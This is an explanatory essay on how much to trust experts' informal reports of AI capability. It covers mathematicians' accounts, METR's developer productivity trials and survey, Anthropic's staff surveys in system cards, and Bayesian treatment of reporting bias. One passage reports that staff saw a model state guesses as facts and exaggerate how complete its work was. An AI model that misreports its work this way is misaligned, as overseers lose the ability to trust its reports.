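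Ryu's method depends on recognizing the useful parts of a wrong answer, which a score based on an answer key would not show. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt told Quanta Magazine that models make basic errors no trained mathematician would make, but also have subtle and correct ideas.

Experts can also be too impressed by a model's answer. They usually know that a model wrote it, unlike the software maintainers in METR's study, and an idea may be new only to them. Several readers recognised the function the model suggested to Aaronson as a standard tool in the study of random matrices. Another reader, Phillip Harris, proposed using the determinant of I − E(θ) instead. Aaronson thought this would simplify the proof and solve one of the paper's open problems, and offered to make Harris a co-author. Aaronson agreed that the model's suggestion should have been obvious to him and Witteveen,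 but argued that a tool that supplies such insights is still extremely useful.

Experts choose what to publish, so they can describe things that a score leaves out, such as how much time they saved, but they are also more likely to write about a success than a failure. In the comments on Aaronson's post, Sam Hopkins described similar exchanges that had mostly produced arguments with hidden mistakes that took a long time to find.

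*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that such accounts list every human intervention, the resources used and who reviewed the result. Aaronson's post documents the human interventions unusually well because it links to the whole conversation.

### Microsoft's "Sparks" paper

The best-known informal evaluation is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published in March 2023 by Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research, who had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4. They concluded that the model could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence. GPT-4 is very weak by current standards, but people still argue about the method.

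The team had two main reasons for not relying on benchmarks. They didn't know what GPT-4 had been trained on, so they had to assume it had seen every public test. They also wanted to know whether it could combine skills from different fields, which standard tests mostly tested separately. They thought an approach closer to psychology would work better, so they made up unusual tasks, such as proving in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes.

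In another task, the team asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. They then altered the code, deleted the horn and asked the model to put it back. GPT-4 put it in the right place, which would be hard to do by reproducing a memorised drawing. Few benchmarks at the time allowed testers to follow up on an answer in this way.

Critics objected that nobody else could repeat the work, because the team had used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released. OpenAI trained the model further for safety before the launch, and Bubeck said in a talk that its unicorn drawings got worse during that training. Marcus complained that outsiders had no access to the training data and had to take the results on trust. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that big companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. That suspicion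 was understandable, since Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, but the team did acknowledge in the paper that its approach was subjective and informal.

Access to the same model would have answered only part of the objection. The model's answers vary from run to run, so readers would also need to know how many unicorn drawings the team asked for and how many were bad.

### Gowers and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro

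*A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) describes a result that Gowers thought would make a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis. He wrote it in May 2026, three months before his argument about the limits of language models. The problems behind the result came from a paper by Mel Nathanson about adding sets of whole numbers. If A is a set, A + A contains every sum of two of its members, including a member added to itself. For A = {0, 1, 3}, the sums are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so A + A has six members. For A = {0, 1, 2}, A + A has only five.

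Nathanson had shown that sets A of k numbers between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1 can produce every possible size of A + A, the set of all sums a + b with a and b in A. He asked whether smaller numbers would be enough. ChatGPT showed in 17 minutes that numbers up to a fixed multiple of k² are enough. For k = 30, 2ᵏ is more than a billion and k² is 900.

Gowers then asked about sums of h members instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already proved a bound that grows exponentially with k. The model first reduced the bound to a slower exponential, which Rajagopal considered a routine modification of his own work. It then reduced the bound to a fixed power of k for each h. Rajagopal called the idea behind this second improvement original and clever, and wrote that he would have been proud to find it after a week or two.

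Gowers described his own mathematical input as zero, but Rajagopal did contribute mathematically. The model built on his method, which used sets whose numbers grow exponentially. Through Gowers, Rajagopal asked the model whether sets of much smaller numbers could play the same role. He had no idea whether such sets existed, but his question directed the model's search.

Gowers checked the first proof himself. Rajagopal, who knew the method best, read the later ones and thought the final one almost certainly correct.

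Gowers picked this kind of paper because it poses more questions than its author has time to study, so some of them are probably not very hard. He also didn't know how far the result would apply to other areas of mathematics, where researchers often explore a set of ideas instead of starting from a question.

### Knuth and Claude Opus 4.6

Donald Knuth, who writes *The Art of Computer Programming*, had worked for several weeks on a puzzle for a future volume. The puzzle has m³ points, each with three coordinates from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows lead out of every point, each raising a different coordinate by 1, with m − 1 going back to 0. The task is to divide all the arrows into three closed tours that each visit every point exactly once, for any m above 2.

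In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found a method for odd m in about an hour. Knuth's friend Filip Stappers ran the model, giving it Knuth's exact wording of the problem and telling it to write up each experiment before starting the next. He had to repeat that instruction many times and restart the model after errors. The model's 31st exploration produced a program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

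Stappers tested the program on every odd m from 3 to 101, and Knuth then proved that it always works. Kim Morrison formalized Knuth's proof in Lean. The result is therefore about as well checked as a mathematical result can be, but the model contributed only the construction.

The puzzle was also favourable because Stappers had already found solutions for every m from 4 to 16, so a general method probably existed. Knuth later found that exactly 760 constructions of the same type work for all odd m, so there were many correct constructions the model could find. The model got stuck on even m, and eventually could no longer write and run its test programs correctly. Within about a week, other people had solved that case with the help of newer models. Knuth included the model's failure on even m in his note, which makes its success easier to judge.

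### Reports from software

Programmers' reports often cover more work but describe it in less detail. The software engineer Sean Goedecke often gives a model a task he is also doing himself. He loses little time if the model fails, and he knows the problem well enough to judge the answer if it succeeds. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, he preferred OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for programming because it got more hard problems right, though it was slower. He doesn't list the problems or count the successes, so readers can't repeat the comparison.

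In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, the programmer ezyang describes asking a model to adapt a program that turns recordings of a text terminal into animated images, so that it would produce plain text instead. The new program didn't divide the recording into frames exactly as the original did. Explaining the rule for frames fixed this, but ezyang thinks the explanation shouldn't have been necessary, since the model had the original code. The post describes the weakness precisely but doesn't name the model.

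A programmer's judgment is also less certain than a mathematical proof because it depends partly on taste and on the project, as METR's study of maintainers showed.

### Experts who changed their minds

Knuth began his note by admitting that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. His earlier experience with it had been poor. cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai* describes a 20-question test he gave ChatGPT in April 2023, in which it made up the chapter structure of a Leon Uris book.

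The first test included general knowledge questions for a chatbot, while in the second a skilled friend of Knuth's spent an hour guiding a model that could run programs. Knuth had good reason to change his mind, but comparing such different tests doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from the model.

Aaronson's change of view is easier to interpret because he had tried similar problems on the first GPT reasoning models a year earlier and got much worse results. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the model, though he may also have become better at prompting. Terence Tao's opinion changed more gradually. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Tao moved from scepticism to a practical but still cautious approach.

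### How ordinary users test by feel

Most people who test models informally aren't trying to solve open problems. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical users, about "vibe-testing", the users' term for judging a model by trying it out. 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When judging answers, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for how well the answer fitted their way of working. Volunteers for such a survey are probably keener on testing models than most people.

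The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. From the survey and these comparisons, they defined vibe-testing as a practice in which people personalize both the input and the criteria for judging the answer. The input includes the kind of task, the background they provide and how strict the constraints are. The criteria include tone, clarity and how tiring the answer is to read. Two people can therefore use the same prompt, agree that both models answered correctly and still prefer different models.

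Itzhak and colleagues tested how much this matters by automating the process for short programming tasks. They invented four users and had a language model rewrite benchmark problems to suit each one. Three language models then compared pairs of answers from each user's point of view. A correct program automatically beat an incorrect one. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, on 100 problems from one benchmark.

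| Invented user | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Personalised prompts reversed the preferred model for two of the four users, while neutral rewording changed almost nothing. This is probably because GPT-5.1 tends to give short solutions by default and GPT-OSS-20B explains at length. The original prompts didn't ask for explanations, so the beginner was judged to prefer the model that gave them anyway. A quick trial with a bare prompt may therefore reflect a model's default style more than its ability.

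The size of these swings is uncertain. Both contestants were among the three judges, and GPT-5.1 also wrote the personalised prompts, though the pattern was mostly similar when another model wrote them. Six graduate students checked a sample of the judgements. They agreed with the model judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but agreement was low on the personalised ones. Personalisation had much less effect in a contest between two closely related models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B.

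### Private test questions

Many users keep a few questions to try on every new model. Reusing the questions makes it easier to compare impressions months apart, and keeping them private guards against contamination. Famous questions lose that protection, such as the programmer Simon Willison's request that every model draw a pelican riding a bicycle, which is so widely known that a developer could easily prepare a model for it.

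A more systematic tester can turn private questions into a small benchmark. The researcher Nicholas Carlini built nearly 100 tests from his own conversations with language models, and most of the tests run the code the model writes. ezyang follows his example but adds a task only after a leading model has failed it, which keeps out tasks that are too easy.

Testing new models on a collection of tasks that an old model failed also makes the new models look better than they are. Suppose the old model solves each of 50 tasks 60% of the time. On the first try it fails about 20 of them, and those 20 go into the collection. A new model that is no better will solve about 12, which looks like progress from zero. The old model would also solve about 12 if it tried again, so a fair comparison requires running both models on the collection. Even then, the tasks may over-represent the old model's particular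 weaknesses.

Goedecke doubts that such questions show much about strong models. Models used to fail simple word puzzles, but now they fail only puzzles so devious that the failure means little. Drawings are also hard to rank. If one model puts the pelican's feet on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, it isn't clear which model is better.

Private questions can be more useful for studying a model's attitudes than for ranking its intelligence. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, Mollick asked several models to rate a business that would deliver guacamole by drone from 1 to 10, ten times each. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but the models differed widely from one another. Grok rated the idea highly and GPT-5 rated it lower, while Mollick would have given it 2 at most. These ratings have no correct answer, but a company that wants business advice would probably like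 to know which models tend to give high ratings.

### Why judging a model can take months

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, many users found it disappointing. About three months later, Goedecke considered both GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex, a model based on it, very strong at long programming tasks. He explains the delay by saying that a few trial questions don't test the skills needed for real work. To judge a model on real work, users have to do the work themselves, or they won't know whether its solution is good. If the model turns out to be bad, they have wasted that time, so many put off trying it. But part of his change of mind may be because GPT-5-Codex was a different model from the one that disappointed people at launch.

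Goedecke also thinks users may stop noticing progress once models surpass them. He says he would lose to both an early-1980s chess program and a modern one, so without another way to measure them, he might conclude that chess programs had stopped improving.

The comparison works best where nobody can check the result. Even a weak chess player can compare two programs by having them play each other and counting the wins. Knuth hadn't found the construction, but he could prove that it was right. Someone who asks for advice on running a company has no such check, and may not be able to tell a brilliant plan from one that only sounds good.

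It is also hard to use a model for months before the next one is released. GPT-6 Astra had a successor in less than three months, so a user who needed three months to judge it would have finished after the newer model came out.

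## How accurate experts' own estimates have proved

Experts who describe using a model usually judge whether its answers were right and estimate what would have happened without it. Scott Aaronson, for example, could check GPT-5's suggestion but could only guess how long his proof would have taken without it. The best tests of such guesses come from programming, where METR has run two trials.

### METR's 2025 trial

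For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Of the 246 tasks, 136 allowed AI and 110 didn't. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, along with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded how long they spent on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

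The coin flip matters because developers normally use AI on the tasks that suit it. A simple comparison of tasks done with and without AI would then mix up the effect of the tool with the difference between the tasks. METR defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a positive number means that AI made the work slower.

METR found that developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. By chance, the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder, so METR used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty. Without that adjustment, the difference would have been 34%.

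The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The measured effect was a 19% increase. Outside experts were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a cut of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%, although METR had described the trial to them in detail and offered to pay them for accuracy.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were so few developers. The confidence interval runs from 2% slower to 39% slower, so AI may have made almost no difference. But even if the true slowdown was 2%, the developers' later estimate was wrong by 22 percentage points.

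METR measured the 19% slowdown with early-2025 tools and developers who knew their projects very well. It found evidence that this familiarity and the size of the projects both contributed to the slowdown, and thought AI might well save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much time current ones save. The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is more likely to still matter, because a better model doesn't make it easier to know how long a task would have taken without it.

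### Why the developers didn't notice

The measured times came from the developers' own records, so their overall impression contradicted their own notes.

One likely reason is that the developers did each task only once. A developer who fixed a bug in 90 minutes with AI never saw how long the same bug would have taken without it. Repeating the task wouldn't have helped, because by then they would have known the solution. Each developer also averaged only about 15 tasks, some lasting minutes and others hours, and a 19% difference is hard to spot among tasks that vary so much.

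METR's screen recordings suggest another reason. When developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the output and doing nothing visible on screen. Some told METR that working with AI took less effort. If people judge time partly by effort, easier work may have felt faster, though METR didn't test this explanation.

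The developers' optimism may have caused part of the slowdown. They could choose not to use AI, so a developer who knew it would slow down a particular task could have done that task without it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including over-optimism and unreliable output, but the trial was too small to separate their effects.

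The same people were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. But they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offered an explanation for this kind of uneven skill in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent decades studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions were often very good, but they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, but long-range political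 forecasting doesn't, even when the forecaster is experienced. They also warned that feeling confident is a poor sign of being right.

Kahneman and Klein noted that a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and not others, which they called fractionated expertise. An auditor may be good at judging ordinary accounts but bad at noticing signs of fraud.

Programmers often find out when their code is wrong, because it crashes, fails a test or comes back from a reviewer. They also learn how long their tasks take. But they almost never learn how long a task would have taken with different tools, so years of experience don't necessarily make them better at estimating that. The economists and machine learning specialists lacked this feedback too, which may be why their expertise didn't help.

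The distinction probably applies to mathematics too, although nobody has run a comparable trial there. A mathematician who checks a proof in their own field is using a skill that colleagues have corrected for years. When the same mathematician estimates that the proof would have taken a student a month, usually nobody can check the estimate. Experts can also misjudge answers, as METR's study of software maintainers showed, but other experts can look at the same answer and disagree.

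In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with simple statistical rules, on questions such as which students would do well and which prisoners would break parole. The rules roughly matched or beat the experts in all but one study. People are less consistent than a rule, which applies the same weights every time, and they are easily swayed by striking cases.

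Meehl allowed for exceptions. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But Meehl worried that experts see such exceptions far too often and overrule a good formula for bad reasons.

His studies mostly concerned forecasts about people, and there is no established formula for AI's effect on someone's work. But his argument suggests that a programmer who wants to know whether a tool saves time would probably do better to flip a coin before each task to decide whether to use it, and record how long each task takes, than to rely on an overall impression at the end of the month.

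### The second trial and the people who refused to work without AI

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results but describes them as an unreliable signal. The table compares the new estimates with the earlier one.

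| Group | Estimated effect of allowing AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more time (slower) | 2% slower to 39% slower |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% less time (faster) | 38% faster to 9% slower |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less time (faster) | 15% faster to 9% slower |

Both later intervals include zero, so the data alone don't establish that AI saved time for either group. METR still thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, mainly because of what participants said.

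The trial had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

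An invented example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that take two hours each, on which AI saves 5%, and two 20-hour tasks, which AI cuts to two hours each. AI would reduce the total time for all ten from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 5%.

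METR therefore regards its estimates as probably too low. This is close to a broken leg in Meehl's sense, because the developers knew something important that the timings didn't contain, and METR was right to listen to them. They were also reporting which tasks they had held back, which they were in a good position to know, rather than estimating a percentage.

The developers who refused gave up paid work, which shows a stronger preference for AI than praise does. But METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so they gave up less by refusing. A strong preference also doesn't prove that AI saves time. Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor, even though AI had slowed the group down on average. One participant in the second compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Walking is slower and more tiring. The refusals show that developers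 valued AI, perhaps for speed or comfort, and quite possibly for both.

Developers may also have some sense of which tasks suit AI. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This is only weak evidence because the overall figures are so uncertain.

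The time developers spend on each task has become harder to measure because some start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they wait. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might reduce refusals. It could also assign each person to use AI for all their tasks or none, but fewer people would probably agree to that.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It published the results in May.

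The survey separated speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, from value, meaning how much more useful the person's work has become. The two can differ a lot because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose someone spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up, and four hours using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours, so the person is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters, the person's work is barely more useful than before.

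The median answer for speed was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves, all without AI, an employer would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. METR had meant the questions about months and fractions to give roughly matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably. A change in wording can evidently change the result considerably, even when people think about the same month of work.

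In answers to one of these questions, the median gain in value rose from 1.3x for March 2025 to 2x for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was about 0.84 times normal. Most respondents did different work from those developers, and value isn't the same as speed, so 1.3x may have been right for them. But the developers' similar estimate is weak support for that figure, because the trial showed that such a belief could be wrong.

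The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though its own staff and their contacts responded far more often. Respondents may have been unusually interested in AI or had unusually strong views about it. About 70% of them were paid, $200 on average, which may have brought in some less enthusiastic people.

METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its employees were more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial. They may instead have overreacted to the trial, or their work may have benefited less from AI. The survey can't settle this because METR didn't measure anyone's output.

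METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims that didn't fit METR's sense of what AI agents could do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The remaining two had given too little information. METR therefore couldn't confirm any of the seven claims, but these were the most extreme answers in the survey and don't show that the medians are wrong. METR considers averages as high as 2x plausible.

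The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That is consistent with a large gain from the tools, but nobody had to give up any pay, and METR used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the salaries.

METR recommends that companies ask managers or productivity researchers about gains instead of relying on workers' own estimates. Managers can see the output of a whole team over time. However, the outside experts in the 2025 trial were even more optimistic than the developers, so people further from the work do not necessarily make more accurate estimates.

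### Staff surveys in system cards

AI companies have used similar estimates to help decide how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, tests and risks, discuss whether the model could automate AI research. This might make AI progress too fast for safety work to keep up. As Anthropic's models reached the top of its automated tests of this ability, the company relied more on its staff's opinions.

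For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45%, which would be alarming, would have given the same answer as one who put it at one in a thousand.

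Five of the 16 didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the participants, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But following up mainly with people who gave worrying answers can only make the result less worrying. One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one didn't answer.

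The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for other reasons, including its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a field of research.

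These problems would make a model look weaker, while the error in METR's first trial made AI look more useful. Readers therefore can't correct every staff survey by lowering its estimates by the same amount. They need to see the questions and know what the respondents thought would depend on their answers.

Productivity estimates in the Opus 4.6 survey ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain, with a mean of 152%. Because there were only 16 respondents, removing a single answer of 700% would lower the mean to about 115%. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, drew on a poll of 130 people on Slack, the company's internal chat system.

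Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for seeming to claim a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos without making the details clear. Even if every employee worked four times as fast, research might speed up by less. If half of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, for example, making the other half four times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast. Redwood still considers staff surveys one of the best available ways to measure such gains, especially for models that outsiders can't use.

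By September 2026, Anthropic was putting most weight on its staff's daily experience. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, gives this experience as the most significant reason for concluding that the model wasn't close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Staff had seen it state guesses as facts, exaggerate how complete its work was and repeat actions that weren't working. They could inspect the work they were judging, so these judgements deserve more trust than a guess about productivity.

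The same card describes a case in which staff's impressions differed from a benchmark score. CoBench, an internal test, asks a model to find the causes of technical problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 5, but staff felt it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the score might be misleading because the model had investigated the problems more briefly. That may be a good reason to overrule the score, as in Meehl's broken-leg case, but Meehl would have wanted evidence beyond the staff's impression. The difference didn't affect the main conclusion, since Anthropic believes a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

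The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a more recent example, an assessment by METR. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on the model's strong result in a contest to train a small language model quickly, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one of its researchers. METR was uncertain but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

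According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also spent 11 weeks between August and October on a much broader investigation of Anthropic. It examined staff surveys, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

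Combining surveys with records of actual progress is better than asking 16 people whether a model could replace a colleague. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have little chance to check how well the employees' accounts matched the company's internal data.

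## How much an expert's report should change a belief

METR's trials showed that experts can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. A proof that other people have checked is much better evidence, but even a flawless proof may reveal little about how good the model is. How much it reveals depends partly on how many other people tried the model and got nothing, which readers rarely know.

### Three claims a report may support

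When an expert reports that a model solved a hard problem, readers may take it as support for any of these claims:

1. The model did this once.
2. The model does this kind of thing reliably.
3. The model is generally intelligent.

One verified success shows that a model solved a particular problem, but not how often it can solve problems of that kind. A computer-checked proof confirms that Claude Opus 4.6's construction for Knuth's puzzle works for every odd m. Estimating a success rate requires a defined class of problems and a count of both successes and failures. The same model got stuck when m is even, so it couldn't reliably solve even this one puzzle.

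How much a success should change a belief also depends on the kind of problem the model solved. In August 2026 Gowers pointed out that many famous AI results in mathematics are counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains that a proof has to cover every case, while a counterexample is a single object that breaks a supposed rule, so a model can keep guessing until it finds one. Such a success is mainly evidence of how well a model does on problems where it can guess and check. Gowers adds that models can also prove difficult statements.

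The third claim is much wider, and one success hardly bears on it. Chess programs beat every human player without being generally intelligent.

Experts often claim less than the people who quote them do. Willison (2025) quotes Aaronson's view that GPT-5 probably couldn't write a whole research paper correctly and well, but could help people get unstuck if they already knew what they were doing. His view is a version of the second claim, limited to one use by skilled people.

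### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) includes a version that uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For a positive medical test, this is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a ratio of 1 and should not change the belief.

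In an invented example, a model is either strong or weak at a class of mathematical problems. A strong model solves 30% of them and a weak one solves 1%. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is strong. An expert then announces that she will give the model one problem from the class and report the result either way, and the model solves it.

likelihood ratio = 0.30 / 0.01 = 30

odds after = 0.25 × 30 = 7.5

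Odds of 7.5 are a probability of 7.5/8.5, so the reader should now be about 88% sure that the model is strong.

The success is convincing because a weak model would rarely have managed it. On easier problems, where a strong model solves 90% and a weak one 25%, the likelihood ratio would be only 3.6, and the belief would rise to 47% instead of 88%. Even the 88% applies only to this class of problems.

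### When readers hear only about successes

Now suppose that 200 experts each give the model one problem, and the reader learns only that at least one of them succeeded. A strong model is almost certain to produce at least one success in 200 attempts, but a weak one probably will too:

strong model: 1 − 0.70²⁰⁰ ≈ 1

weak model: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The likelihood ratio is about 1.15, and the belief rises from 20% to about 22%.

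The successful expert might publish the same account in both cases, with the same problem and correct proof. The evidence is weaker in the second case because someone was likely to have a success to report anyway. Reporting bias can therefore mislead readers even when every published report is true.

Medical research has a similar problem. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the probability that a finding is true when at least one of n independent teams has reported it:

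R(1 − βⁿ) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ − Rβⁿ)

R is the odds that the effect is real before anyone studies it, β is the chance that a study misses a real effect, and α is the chance that a study finds an effect that isn't there. With R = 0.25, β = 0.70, α = 0.01 and n = 200, the formula gives 22%, as in the example of the 200 experts.

Ioannidis applies the formula to a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten really affect the risk of schizophrenia. Any one variant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. A single positive study raises that to about 12 in 10,000. If ten teams test the same variant and at least one gets a positive result, the formula gives only about 2.5 in 10,000 (the essay prints 1.5).

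AI companies and researchers often report successes without the number of attempts. Tao told Quanta Magazine that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". When OpenAI published its solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, it said each had cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

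### How a count of attempts restores the evidence

The evidence becomes useful again if the reader learns the number of attempts and successes. In the example, each success multiplies the odds by 30, and each failure multiplies them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71.

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the model is strong |
|---|---|---|
| One success in one announced trial | 30 | 88% |
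| At least one success in 200 attempts | 1.15 | 22% |
| Exactly one success in 5 attempts | 7.5 | 65% |
| Exactly one success in 10 attempts | 1.3 | 25% |
| Exactly one success in 20 attempts | 0.04 | 1% |
| Exactly three successes in 10 attempts | about 2,400 | 99.8% |

One success in 20 attempts should make the reader much less confident that the model is strong, since a strong model would have solved about six. The results of all 200 attempts would leave almost no doubt about whether the model is strong, because a strong model would solve about 60 problems and a weak one about two.

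Some mathematicians report an AI system's failures along with its successes, so readers don't have to guess how many went unmentioned. Tao and three colleagues, two of them from Google DeepMind, tested that company's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system writes programs and improves them by trial and error. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. The team chose the problems, so the success rate of about a third may not apply to other kinds of mathematics.

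The First Proof project chooses its problems in advance. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes its second batch, ten research problems whose contributors knew the solutions but had never posted them online. Expert referees graded the answers of four AI systems, and at least one system passed on seven of the ten.

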